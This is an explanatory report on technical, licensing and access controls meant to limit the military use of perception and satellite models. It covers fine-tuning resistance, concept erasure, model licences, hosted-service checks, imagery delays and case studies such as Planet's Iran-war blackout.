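| SOPHON | 96.2% | 10.0% | 15.2% |

The model trained with non-transferable learning did as well on the forbidden task as one with no protection. SOPHON held accuracy on the forbidden task near the 10% expected from guessing, and did the same on four other forbidden datasets, but it lowered accuracy on the permitted task by 3.4 percentage points. Across five network designs, accuracy on the forbidden task after fine-tuning was at most 18%.

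The protection weakened with longer training. When Deng and colleagues added 30 epochs in the settings where accuracy had begun to rise, accuracy reached 50–79% on average. At the top of that range, the forbidden user did 10–13% better than with a random network, but needed about ten times as many epochs. The forbidden images used in the simulation and in the real fine-tuning also came from the same dataset. A military user would probably have images from other places and sensors, and it is unclear how well the protection would hold with those images.

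Much of the later work concerns image generators. *GIFT* (2025) and *Patronus* (2025) both aim to keep a generator from producing forbidden pictures after someone fine-tunes it, and *GIFT* reports better resistance than two earlier methods. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) examines how easily later training can restore a concept removed from a generator. The builder of a generator objects to the picture itself, but a perception model has no forbidden output of that kind to suppress, because a picture of a collapsed house is the same for a relief team and a strike planner.

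### Slowing down fine-tuning

In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025) asked when such protection is possible at all. They studied the kind of adaptation that takes the least compute, in which the user leaves the backbone unchanged and trains only a new head, as HASTE does.

Training a head means moving step by step towards the weights with the lowest error. The speed depends on the condition number κ, the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the error. When κ is close to 1, the error is shaped like a round bowl, and each step leads almost straight to the bottom. When κ is large, it is shaped like a long, narrow valley, and progress along the floor is slow. After t steps, the squared distance to the best weights is at most

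(1 − 1/κ)^t × (squared distance at the start)

A reduction to 1% of the starting value is guaranteed after 44 steps when κ = 10, but only after about 4,600 steps when κ = 1,000. Immunization raises κ for the forbidden task, keeps it low for the permitted one, and trains the model on the permitted task as usual.

The team tried this on house prices and handwritten digits, then on networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The forbidden tasks were recognising car models (Stanford Cars) and recognising the country where a photograph was taken (Country211). For a vision transformer, κ rose about eightfold for the cars and 21-fold for the countries. Accuracy on the permitted task rose slightly, from 81.8% to 82.8% for the cars and 83.2% for the countries. For ResNet18, an older and smaller network, κ rose only 2.4-fold for the cars and 3.3-fold for the countries,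 and accuracy on the permitted task fell from 68.2% to 62.4% and 65.0%, respectively.

With the same amount of training, the immunized networks had lower accuracy on the cars than any of the alternatives the team tried. But the method slows learning of the forbidden task and doesn't necessarily prevent it. HASTE refits its head within seconds, so even with a 21-fold slowdown, its user might wait only a few minutes. The team also tested only new heads, not further training of the whole backbone.

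The theory shows when the method cannot work. The curvature of the error comes from the matrix

H = θᵀKθ

where θ stands for the backbone and K is computed from the images. If the images for the two tasks vary in the same directions, in the same order of importance, no backbone can make one task slow and keep the other fast. The labels do not appear in H at all. If a relief team and a strike planner train their heads on the same images, H is the same matrix for both, and any slowdown affects them equally. This would be true even if they wanted different labels, such as "school" and "damaged".

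*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) describes a way to limit fine-tuning without naming a forbidden task. The method concentrates a language model's training in a small part of the network and keeps secret which part it is. Users who have this information can fine-tune the model normally, but fine-tuning becomes unstable for everyone else. A builder could use this method when nobody can separate civilian tasks from military ones, but would have to decide who gets the information, much as a provider decides who gets an account.

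### Erasing a concept from the embeddings

Some providers share embeddings without sharing the images. They can try to remove one concept from the embeddings before release. *LEACE* (2023) gives an exact formula for doing so:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is an embedding and μ is the average embedding. W rescales embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result from x removes those directions and changes the embedding as little as possible.

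A linear classifier multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results. The proof accompanying the formula shows that no linear classifier can do better than giving every example the same score if and only if every class has the same average embedding. If a provider erased "damaged" in this way, damaged and intact buildings would have the same average embedding, so the logistic regression in HASTE, which is a linear classifier, could no longer distinguish them.

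The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose one number in the embedding is 0 for every intact building and either −1 or +1, equally often, for damaged ones. The average is 0 for both classes, so a linear classifier learns nothing from it, but a classifier that squares the number separates the two classes perfectly. *LEACE* leaves this case open and conjectures that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without harming the rest of the embedding, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose.

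The main test used the same biographies as the self-destructing models. After the erasure, linear classifiers could do no better than guess a person's gender, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Erasing a concept that many tasks rely on does more harm to performance. When the researchers removed parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect.

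*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that erasure also causes problems when the permitted and forbidden facts are linked. Suppose the permitted task is to find large vehicles, and the forbidden fact is whether a vehicle is armoured. Suppose also that 90% of armoured vehicles in a region are large, compared with 30% of the others. An ideal size score is 1 for every large vehicle and 0 for every small one, so it averages 0.9 for armoured vehicles and 0.3 for the rest. The linear guarantee requires these averages to be equal. To meet this requirement, the score must either lose its information about size or differ, on average, between armoured and other vehicles of the same size, which reveals something about the armour.

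Their main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The permitted task was to find a collapsed lung, and the forbidden fact was whether the patient had a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The scores below use the same ranking measure as the tests of HASTE's heads, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

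| Classifier and task | Original embeddings | After LEACE | After the team's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, collapsed lung | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Nonlinear classifier, collapsed lung | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Strongest attack, chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE reduced performance more for the honest user with a linear classifier than for the strongest attack. It did weaken attacks that also used a linear classifier, lowering their score from 0.822 to 0.606. The team's own method, which erases the tube separately within each diagnosis, recovered most of the lost accuracy but hid the tube no better.

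He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes on photographs of celebrities, using four backbones. LEACE left at least 91% of the forbidden information that the original embeddings had offered beyond what could be inferred from the permitted attribute. The researchers advise providers worried about nonlinear classifiers to use nonlinear erasure designed for the permitted task, or to rely on access restrictions and data use agreements.

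He and colleagues kept their backbones unchanged, so their tests don't show what fine-tuning a backbone would restore. Editing shared embeddings also protects only those embeddings, because anyone with the image and the original backbone can compute a new one with nothing erased.

### Damage, vehicles and people

The experiments with the best results used permitted and forbidden tasks with different images or labels, such as ImageNette and CIFAR-10. Builders of perception models often have no such difference to work with. The separability test shows this for building damage, where civilian and military users both ask whether the same building is standing.

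Training a model to fail on cities at war, so that militaries can't use it there, would also keep it from civilians who need it. Bombing destroyed much of Aleppo during the Syrian civil war, and the earthquake of February 2023 brought down more buildings there. A model trained to fail on Aleppo because of the war would also have failed to map the earthquake damage for relief workers. Relief agencies need damage maps during wars too.

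The civilian and military uses of person detection are just as hard to separate. A drone searching a flooded valley for survivors has to detect people from above, some of them partly hidden, and so does a drone searching for soldiers. Training could perhaps suppress a label such as "armed", but the model would still output each person's position.

There is more scope to limit what a model learns about vehicles, because an armoured vehicle looks different from a bus. SOPHON's label-based version could in principle suppress "armoured vehicle" and keep "bus" and "lorry". But the features that separate a bus from a lorry, such as length, outline and shadow, also help to identify a tank. The builder would also have to collect labelled images of armoured vehicles to suppress the class, which Henderson and colleagues acknowledge as a risk.

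The published tests also leave out much of what makes a backbone useful to relief teams, which is that they can adapt it to new tasks. The lab behind HASTE used the same workflow for burned vehicles and floods, tasks that the backbone's builders had not planned for. Henderson and colleagues, Deng and colleagues, and Zheng and colleagues tested the permitted task included in training. None showed that a protected model adapts to new permitted tasks as easily as an ordinary one. If protection makes all adaptation harder, a satellite backbone loses most of its value.

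A limit doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Henderson and colleagues tried to make misuse take so much data, computing power and skill that a forbidden user would rather start from scratch. An army with its own engineers can meet those demands, but an armed group without image analysts may not be able to. Deng and colleagues found that the forbidden user needed about ten times as many epochs, which is evidence that a limit can make misuse harder.

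For building damage, the extra computation would probably be small. Fine-tuning the Ukrainian damage model took about six minutes on one graphics processor, so ten times as much computation would take an hour. An armed group could also start from one of the unprotected backbones that are already public. The limit would matter only if the protected model were much better than those, and then it would also hinder relief organisations. A local aid group that wants to adapt a model to its own city may have no more computing power or expertise than the armed group.

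The argument is stronger where the tasks really differ. A model that counts seals on sea ice from aerial photographs does not have to recognise vehicles, and its users would lose little if it were hard to adapt to that task. SOPHON's performance drop of about three percentage points might then be acceptable, even if the protection only delays a determined user. The builder should still compare the protected model with the best public backbone, as when deciding whether to leave out a class.

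Ai2's OlmoEarth, the satellite model that maps mangroves, relies on its licence instead. Herzog and colleagues released the weights for anyone to use, modify and share, but the licence restricts military, defence-related and extractive industry applications. A licence can treat two users differently even when they need the same output, which training cannot do, but it does not stop a user who ignores it.

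## Releasing the weights or running the model as a service

A licence like OlmoEarth's can forbid an army from using a model that would work well for it. How far the provider can enforce the ban depends largely on whether it has released the weights or hosts the model itself.

| What the provider can do | Open weights | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Know | How often people download the file, and their names if the site asks | Who holds each account, what they send and when |
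| Refuse | A download request, but not a copy passed on by someone else | A customer, a purpose or a single image |
| Detect | Only what users publish or outsiders uncover | Unusual volumes, places or subjects, if someone checks the logs |
| Stop | The licence, but not the use | The account, though the customer keeps earlier outputs |

Providers of open weights often learn little about who uses them. The download page for Ai2's *OlmoEarth-v1-Nano*, the smallest OlmoEarth model, showed 3,590 downloads in a month, but not who the users were or what they wanted. Meta collects a little more information for DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and for SAM 3. Users have to request access and give contact details before they can download either model from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. However, anyone who has downloaded the file can copy it for someone who hasn't given Meta their details.

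### How licences came to bar military use

Meta released DINOv2 in April 2023 under a licence that ruled out commercial use, then switched it that August to Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that allows military use. Meta also released the first two versions of SAM under Apache 2.0.

Meta wrote its own licences for the newer models. The *DINOv3 License* (2025) prohibits activities covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules on arms exports. It also prohibits "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls, including those related to military or warfare purposes". The *SAM License* (2025), which covers SAM 3, contains the same sentence.

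Lawyers could read that sentence narrowly, as barring only the military uses that sanctions or export rules already forbid, or broadly, as barring military use in general. Under the narrow reading, many armies could use the models freely. A National Guard unit mapping a burned town might be allowed under the narrow reading but in breach under the broad one. A builder who wants to ban military use should do so in a separate clause.

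Both licences also cover whatever users build from the models. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the terms, and that person must then delete the files. But neither licence gives Meta a right to inspect a user's records, and both state that Meta "does not process any information" about how people use the models, so Meta would have to hear about a breach from someone else.

OlmoEarth's licence is broader and clearer, since it restricts military and defence-related use whether or not any export rule applies. One of the model's authors is Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a fast object detector that became one of the most widely used in the field, and put no limits on who could use it. In February 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military applications and the privacy concerns. He returned to the field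 with OlmoEarth, although the paper doesn't credit him with the restriction on military use.

### Responsible AI licences and their enforcement

Many of these clauses are modelled on the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL). The developer attaches a list of forbidden uses, and anyone who passes on the model, or something built from it, must attach the same list. BLOOM, a language model from an international research project, was released under such a licence in 2022. Ai2 adopted the idea for its ImpACT licences, arguing that a licence, unlike an ethics statement, creates legal obligations that a developer can enforce.

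Ai2 sorts each model or dataset under these licences by risk. Users may share a low-risk item and anything they make from it. With a medium-risk item they may share only what they make from it, and with a high-risk item they may share nothing. A model trained on a dataset counts as something made from it, so the dataset's forbidden uses are also forbidden for that model. Ai2's *ImpACT License Low Risk* requires users to write the restrictions into every later agreement as an enforceable term.

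A user who breaks the restrictions has 30 days to correct the breach. After that, Ai2 may publicly name the user and announce that it has ended their licence. Being named could worry a company or a university, but an army already fighting a war would probably not care.

Ai2 has used its ImpACT licences less than it planned. It intended to use them first for its OLMo language models but released those models under Apache 2.0 in 2024. It also moved Dolma, the text collection behind OLMo, from an ImpACT licence to a permissive one. OlmoEarth has a separate licence.

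There seems to be no reported court case in which a developer enforced a ban on military use against a military user. The best-known breach involves Llama, Meta's family of language models, whose terms barred military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at an institute of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model to answer military questions. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take the model back.

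Days later, Meta announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, as an exception to the same terms. The need for an exception suggests that the ban had mattered to American contractors, though it had not stopped the Chinese researchers. The owner can also lift a ban whenever it chooses.

The licence's legal basis is also uncertain, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, which a computer produces during training. If it does not, the licence works only as a contract, which binds the people who accepted it but not those who got a copy from them. Even if copyright does protect weights, a court can't order the US government to stop using them without permission. The owner can only sue for compensation.

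A contractor that sells software to an army usually has to promise that it holds the rights to everything in it, so its lawyers check the licences of the models it uses. If a licence bars military use, the contractor can look for a model without that restriction or train one.

### What it costs to replace a restricted model

Herzog and colleagues published the computing time for each OlmoEarth model. The base model took 2,989 hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. If an hour costs $3, which is an assumption, that comes to 2,989 × $3 = $8,967, or about $9,000. Later versions were cheaper:

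| Version of the base model | GPU-hours for training | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 2,989 | about $9,000 |
| v1.1 | about 1,760 | about $5,300 |
| v1.2 | 1,012 | about $3,000 |
| v1.3 | 539 | about $1,600 |

The figure for v1.1 is an estimate from *OlmoEarth v1.1*, which reports that training took 1.7 times fewer GPU-hours than it did for v1. *OlmoEarth v1.2* (Tseng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 3.0-fold saving in training, which is consistent with the GPU-hours (2,989 / 1,012 = 2.95).

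Tseng and colleagues report that v1.2 takes 5.3 times less computation to run than v1 on tasks that use Sentinel-2 images, but a copy of *OlmoEarth v1.2* on Ai2's website gives 2.9 times. The v1.1 report also gives 2.9, so the website copy probably carried over the old number. The difference affects the cost of making maps but not of training a replacement.

In *OlmoEarth v1.3*, Tseng, Bastani and colleagues (2026) reduced training time further, by almost half. The same team made all these savings within a year of the first release, while keeping overall performance about the same. A developer's own research can therefore quickly reduce the cost of getting around its licence, even if the licence doesn't change.

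A replacement model also needs training data. Herzog and colleagues describe the OlmoEarth licence as covering the weights, datasets and code. But Ai2 posted the training dataset under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that allows any use, including military use, as long as the user gives credit. Someone who downloads the data can probably rely on those terms, and Creative Commons licences are irrevocable, so Ai2 could not take back that permission.

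Restricting the dataset would not have achieved much, because most of it comes from public sources, including public-domain Landsat images and Sentinel images that the European Space Agency provides for free. A contractor could collect the images again with extra work.

The training code does come with the restriction, as Ai2's *A library for developing earth system foundation models* states. A contractor that wanted to stay within the terms would have to write its own code. The papers describe the method in detail, down to the batch size of 512 and the 667,200 training steps, so this would take skilled engineers but no new research. If two engineers took three months at $15,000 a month each, they would cost $90,000, ten times as much as the computing for v1.

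The estimate still leaves out failed runs and storage for about 10 terabytes of data. Training and testing all four original model sizes took 13,179 GPU-hours, or about $40,000, not counting earlier experiments. But even $100,000 or $200,000 would be a small expense for an army. An armed group might find it harder to hire the engineers than to pay for the chips.

Many users wouldn't need to train a model from scratch, because TerraMind, a satellite model from IBM and the European Space Agency, is available under Apache 2.0. Herzog and colleagues fine-tuned TerraMind and OlmoEarth to detect ships. On radar images, TerraMind had an F1 score of 79.6 and OlmoEarth's base model 79.2. On optical images from Sentinel-2, OlmoEarth led by 78.8 to 74.7. A navy that respected OlmoEarth's licence and used TerraMind instead would lose about four points on optical images and nothing on radar.

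Since v1.3, a user may not need to run the model either. Tseng and colleagues calculated embeddings for every 10-metre square of land for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and for some countries back to 2017. Calculating one year of global embeddings took about 14,000 H100 hours, or $42,000 at the same price. Anyone can read the embeddings without an account or an access key. The licence still forbids military use, but Ai2 has no customer list that it could check for military users.

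Ai2 also has a web page that finds places similar to one the user clicks. An ecologist can click on a wetland to find others like it, and a military analyst could try the same with an airfield. The squares are too coarse to show individual vehicles, and there is no evidence that an armed force has used the page this way.

### Contracts for satellite images

OlmoEarth works with free images, but a user who wants to see single buildings or vehicles generally needs sharper ones from a commercial supplier. The supplier can therefore also restrict use through its contract. Unlike a provider of open weights, it knows who its customers are because they pay for the images.

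Some suppliers sort customers by type. BlackSky's *Product & services (usage rights)* sets separate licence rights and prices for the US government, for the defence and intelligence services of other countries, and for "commercial" customers, which means everyone else. An aid agency is therefore in the same category as an oil company. The page forbids illegal use and unauthorised sharing but not using the images to choose or assess targets, which is unsurprising because BlackSky sells to armed forces.

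EarthDaily's *GEOSYS DATASET CONTENT End-User License Agreement*, last revised in November 2021, lists eleven kinds of customer, including an office of a national military, an intelligence agency and a non-governmental organisation in one country. All of them get the same rights, and none of the terms bars military use. EarthDaily can inspect a customer's records, ask for assurances and seek a court order to stop a breach. These powers are stronger than those Meta has over users of DINOv3, but using the images to plan an attack would not in itself breach the contract.

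The EarthDaily terms restrict a relief agency more than an army. Without written permission, customers may not publish the images or anything they make from them, even if it contains no imagery. A relief agency therefore needs permission to post a damage map for other agencies, while a military unit that keeps its damage assessment secret already complies.

Open Cosmos' *Data Product License Agreement*, in force since July 2026, bars customers from using Multi-150, one of the British company's image products, for "military offensive operations, weapons targeting, or targeting-support purposes". The ban also covers anything made from the images, including the output of an object detector. Battle damage assessment probably counts as targeting support, because militaries use it to decide whether to attack again. The ban does not affect damage maps made for aid.

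The clause applies only to that product. For other images, the agreement forbids end uses that are illegal "including but not limited to military, defence, or intelligence purposes unless expressly authorized", which is ambiguous in the same way as Meta's wording. Enforcement is also limited. When Open Cosmos ends a contract, the customer must delete the images, confirm the deletion in writing and allow an audit of it. The customer may keep earlier work that is fully separate from the images, and a list of damaged buildings would qualify.

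### Checking customers and approving purposes

A provider that hosts its model can control who uses it and how. Before opening an account, the provider can check the customer's identity, ownership and sanctions status, ask what the customer wants to do, and approve only that use. Afterwards, it can log each request and close the account if the customer breaks the terms.

Microsoft's limits on face recognition show how purpose approval works. In June 2022 the company stopped giving new customers automatic access to the face recognition tools in Azure, its cloud service. New customers had to apply, describe their planned use and wait for approval, and existing customers had a year to do the same. Detecting a face in a picture without identifying the person remained open to everyone. Separately, Microsoft had said in 2020 that it would not sell face recognition to US police departments until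 the country had a national law on it.

Microsoft also withdrew features that guessed a person's emotions, age or gender, but kept them available to Seeing AI, its own app that describes the world to blind people. A provider can easily make that kind of exception with a hosted model, by allowing an output for one approved purpose and denying it for others, but it is almost impossible with a downloaded model.

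Approval depends on what the applicant says. A relief agency may pass a map to the army that controls the roads, or a company may resell access. A social media platform faces the same difficulty when it sells posts to Dataminr, an alert service with government clients. Contracts can require customers to name their own users and hold those users to the same terms, as Open Cosmos requires of its partners, but checking gets harder each time data or access is passed on.

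Usage logs help catch misuse only if someone checks them. Suppose a provider has 10,000 business accounts and 20 of them break its ban on using the model for targeting. An automatic check flags 18 of the 20, along with 1% of the others, or about 100 accounts. Only about 15% of the flags are right, but staff can easily review 118 accounts. Checking gets much harder if the provider promises not to look at what customers send, as cloud companies often do for good reasons. An aid agency, for example, may not want a company to keep pictures of a refugee camp, since the pictures could leak or a government could demand them.

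A hosted model also leaves out users without a reliable connection, such as rescue teams after an earthquake has cut the phone network. They can run open weights on a laptop.

Ai2 lets anyone download OlmoEarth's weights and also runs the model on a hosted platform. Its launch announcement invited organisations to sign up for access to the platform, with priority for work on conservation, food security and wildfires. Ai2's terms require users of its hosted services to follow its Responsible Use Guidelines. *The OlmoEarth Platform* (2026) explains that organisations with strong engineering teams need only the open model, while most environmental groups don't have the staff or infrastructure to run it. Ai2's checks therefore fall mainly on small organisations, since an army with engineers can run the model without the platform.

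### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025, The Guardian and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud since 2022. Sources in the unit said the system had helped prepare air strikes in Gaza. Microsoft's terms already forbade mass surveillance of civilians.

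Microsoft had reviewed the Israeli military's use of its products a few months earlier. In May it said it had found no evidence that the products had harmed people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the Guardian report, it hired outside lawyers for a second review. The reviewers examined Microsoft's business records without opening the customer's files, and found evidence that supported parts of the report, including how much storage the ministry of defence used in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

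On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. It continued its other work for the Israeli military, such as cybersecurity.

Because Microsoft hosted the services, it could check billing and usage records and switch the services off, which it could not have done with a downloaded model. But journalists detected the breach, about three years after the system started. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first story, and that sources expected the data to go to Amazon's cloud. The withdrawal delayed and inconvenienced the unit, but there is no sign that it ended the surveillance.

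### Google Photos and Clearview AI

Face recognition in Gaza also shows that a consumer service can be put to military use when nobody has to state a purpose. In March 2024 The New York Times reported that Israeli intelligence officers had uploaded pictures of known people to Google Photos and used its search function to find the same faces in other images. The officers said that it worked better than a specialised system from the Israeli firm Corsight when faces were partly covered. The wider face recognition programme wrongly flagged some civilians as wanted militants.

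Google replied that the product is free to the public and does not identify unknown people. That is correct, but the officers could still use it this way because Google Photos groups pictures of the same face and they already had the names. As with a damage map, the model supplied a general match and the officers added the military meaning.

The company could close such an account, but the account would be hard to find. Google Photos has more than a billion users, so a check that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce more than ten million false alarms. The check would also mean inspecting private family albums. Hosting gives a provider much less control when the service is open to anyone with an email address.

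Clearview AI, by contrast, chose its military customer. The company built a face search engine from billions of pictures collected from websites and social media. In March 2022 it gave Ukraine's defence ministry free access, and its chief executive said it had not offered the service to Russia. Ukrainian users had to enter a case number and a reason before each search, according to Reuters.

Time magazine reported that by November 2023 more than 1,500 officials at 18 Ukrainian agencies were using Clearview. They had identified more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials and found more than 190 abducted Ukrainian children. Clearview knew its customer and required a reason for every search, which is about as much as any provider could ask. But a typed reason doesn't show whether an identification was right or what happened to the person afterwards. The checks also didn't keep the model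 out of the war, because the company wanted it to be used there.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Limits on use are hardest to keep when the customer is a powerful state. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on using it for all lawful purposes. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Within a day, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said included the same kinds of safeguards. The blogger drew337494 objected in *Perfectly Transparent* that a contract for "all lawful purposes" allows anything already legal, such as analysing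 personal data the government has bought. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, and in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Anthropic kept its limits, but the Pentagon replaced it almost immediately, and a smaller supplier might not have survived the dispute.

### Who the restrictions leave out

Restrictions are useful even if they don't stop every army. They show engineers and customers what the builder considers acceptable, and staff can cite them when a sales team wants an exception. They also bind firms that care about being sued or losing a contract. Microsoft could publicly justify acting against Unit 8200 by citing its terms, although it acted late.

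The argument against licence restrictions is that they may most hinder people the builder wants to help. Armed forces, including the US National Guard, do much of the world's rescue work, and in some countries they run civil defence. Army engineers clear mines from farmland. A licence that bars all military and defence-related use bars these people too, and they are more likely to obey it than an armed group is.

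To show how the types of clause differ, the table applies the wording of three of them to concrete users. It is not a prediction of how a court would decide. The tasks are only examples, since OlmoEarth's 10-metre images are too coarse for some of them.

| User and task | OlmoEarth's ban on military and defence use | Open Cosmos's ban on targeting support | EarthDaily's standard terms |
|---|---|---|---|
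| Aid agency publishing a damage map | Allowed | Allowed | Needs written permission |
| National Guard unit mapping a burned town | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Army engineers clearing mines from farmland | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Military staff updating a no-strike list | Barred | Unclear | Allowed |
| Strike planner checking damage after an attack | Barred | Barred | Allowed |

The Open Cosmos wording comes closest to separating relief from attack. It handles no-strike lists poorly, because they are part of targeting but exist to protect people. A builder could fix this by barring use of the model to choose, attack or assess a target, with exceptions for disaster relief, humanitarian demining and the protection of civilian sites.

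A purpose clause is harder to enforce than a blanket ban, because an outsider can often tell whether a user belongs to an army, but not whether a mine detector is clearing a field for farmers or a path for tanks. It therefore makes sense to combine a purpose clause with hosting, where the provider can ask what a customer is doing and withdraw access later. For open weights, a blanket ban with an address for requesting exceptions is simpler. But the address helps only if someone answers quickly, because a rescue coordinator has a day or two at most.

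Software developers also object to licences that restrict use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that exclude a field of work. A tool that combines several restricted models has to comply with each model's list of forbidden uses. If Microsoft's lab added DINOv3 to HASTE, it would have to work out whether a National Guard analyst could still use the tool after a hurricane.

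## Delaying, coarsening or withholding imagery and detections

An image supplier often cannot tell whether a customer is clearing mines to make farmland safe or to let tanks through. It can give all customers older images, blurrier images, images with gaps, or images without labels. A model's builder can limit its detections in the same ways. Each limit also hinders civilian users, so it is worth having only if it hinders military users more.

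### Five ways to publish less

| Control | What the supplier does | Who loses most | Who loses little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Releases each image after a fixed wait | People tracking moving objects, and rescue teams | People documenting past damage |
| Lower resolution | Enlarges the pixels | People identifying aircraft, vehicles or single houses | People mapping crops, forests or floods |
| Blocked areas | Removes everything inside a boundary | Everyone who needs that area | Everyone else |
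| Fewer annotations | Publishes images without labels, or drops some classes | Users without analysts | Armies with their own analysts and models |
| Case-by-case release | Has staff judge each request | People in a hurry | Customers the staff already trust |

Delay works best against an attacker who is looking for things that move. Suppose that objects of one type stay in a place for an average time τ and leave at a steady rate. The share still there after a delay t is

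e^(−t/τ)

which is the same curve as for labels that go out of date. The average stays in this table are assumptions, chosen to show the pattern.

| Object | Average stay | Still there after 24 hours | After 96 hours | After 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile missile launcher | 6 hours | 2% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Aircraft parked at a base | 3 days | 72% | 26% | 1% |
| Air-defence battery | 30 days | 97% | 88% | 63% |
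| Hangar, school or hospital | Many years | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |

Delaying the release of imagery does little to protect fixed sites. A radar station that a missile wrecked on Monday is probably still wrecked two weeks later, so an image released after that delay can still help the attacker decide whether to hit it again.

Delays hurt relief teams most. A damage map delayed by 96 hours arrives too late for rescue coordinators, who need it within hours, and for emergency managers who have to act in the first three days. After 14 days, the map is useful mainly to people who document harm. Geoawesome, a website about mapping, similarly wrote that a 24-hour delay on European satellite images makes them less useful for following fast events but preserves their value for later analysis.

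Lower resolution hides objects according to their size. An F-22 fighter is about 19 metres long, so it spans about 38 pixels in an image with 50-centimetre pixels, six with 3-metre pixels and two with 10-metre pixels. With 3-metre pixels, an analyst could probably see that a plane was there but not which type. However, a small house is about 10 metres wide, so any blurring that hides the fighter also hides the house. A US law long kept American firms' images of Israel blurrier than their other images, and regulators relaxed the limit in 2020 because foreign firms were selling sharper images of the country.

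Withholding imagery of an area hides both its military and civilian sites. The school at Minab stood on the same block as a naval compound, so withholding imagery of the compound and its immediate surroundings would have hidden the school's fence and sports field too. A small gap in an otherwise complete map also shows an adversary where to look. The supplier can disguise the sensitive site by withholding imagery of a much larger area, but then more civilians lose access to imagery.

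Leaving out annotations hinders users who can't read satellite images themselves, including armed groups without analysts but also most small aid agencies. An army can add the missing labels itself.

When a supplier releases imagery or detections case by case, its staff can consider the purpose of each request. They can give a picture of a collapsed hospital to a relief agency and refuse it to a stranger. This takes time, and the staff have to judge purposes they can't check. It also lets the supplier decide whose work is in the public interest.

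A builder can apply different controls to different outputs of one model. For a city under attack, it might publish blocked roads and district totals of damaged homes immediately, give the building-level map to aid agencies it has vetted, and publish that map in full a month later. An agency could still pass the map on, but the public would get useful information on the first day.

### Planet's blackout in the Iran war

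Planet's more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land every day, and newsrooms relied on its images in the first week of the Iran war. On 2 March 2026, CNN published pictures of a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review account of the blackout.

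On 6 March, Planet began holding back new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones for 96 hours. Customers usually got images within a few hours. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the delay did not cover Iran, so it affected images of the US bases that Iran was attacking but not of the places that the United States was bombing. Planet had earlier delayed images of Gaza by 30 days.

A few days later, Planet extended the delay to 14 days and the area it covered to all of Iran. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) dates Planet's note to customers to 9 March, while CJR gives 11 March. Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government and wanted to keep adversaries from using its images to attack allied forces and civilians. A spokesperson said no government had required the change, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies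 restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

On 4 April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely. Planet would hold back images dating from 9 March onwards and expected to do so until the war ended, according to the Reuters report *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (Shakil, 2026). It would release single images for urgent needs or in the public interest. US satellite licences allow the government to order such a halt, but it has never formally used that power and made a voluntary request instead.

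Planet would not say how large the blocked area was. BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, tried the company's portal and found that the block seemed to include Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. An expert told the BBC that firms with military contracts sometimes comply "voluntarily" for commercial reasons. Defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business, according to CJR, and grew by more than 50% in a year. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that Planet complied for commercial reasons, but there is no evidence that anyone threatened its contracts.

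Planet's satellites kept taking pictures during the blackout, and the company stored them while its software hid them from customers. SatNews reported on 5 July that Planet had quietly restored access to the archive after nearly four months. Researchers could then see craters and collapsed buildings around Isfahan and Bushehr in the older images, but the images came too late for anyone who had needed a map in April.

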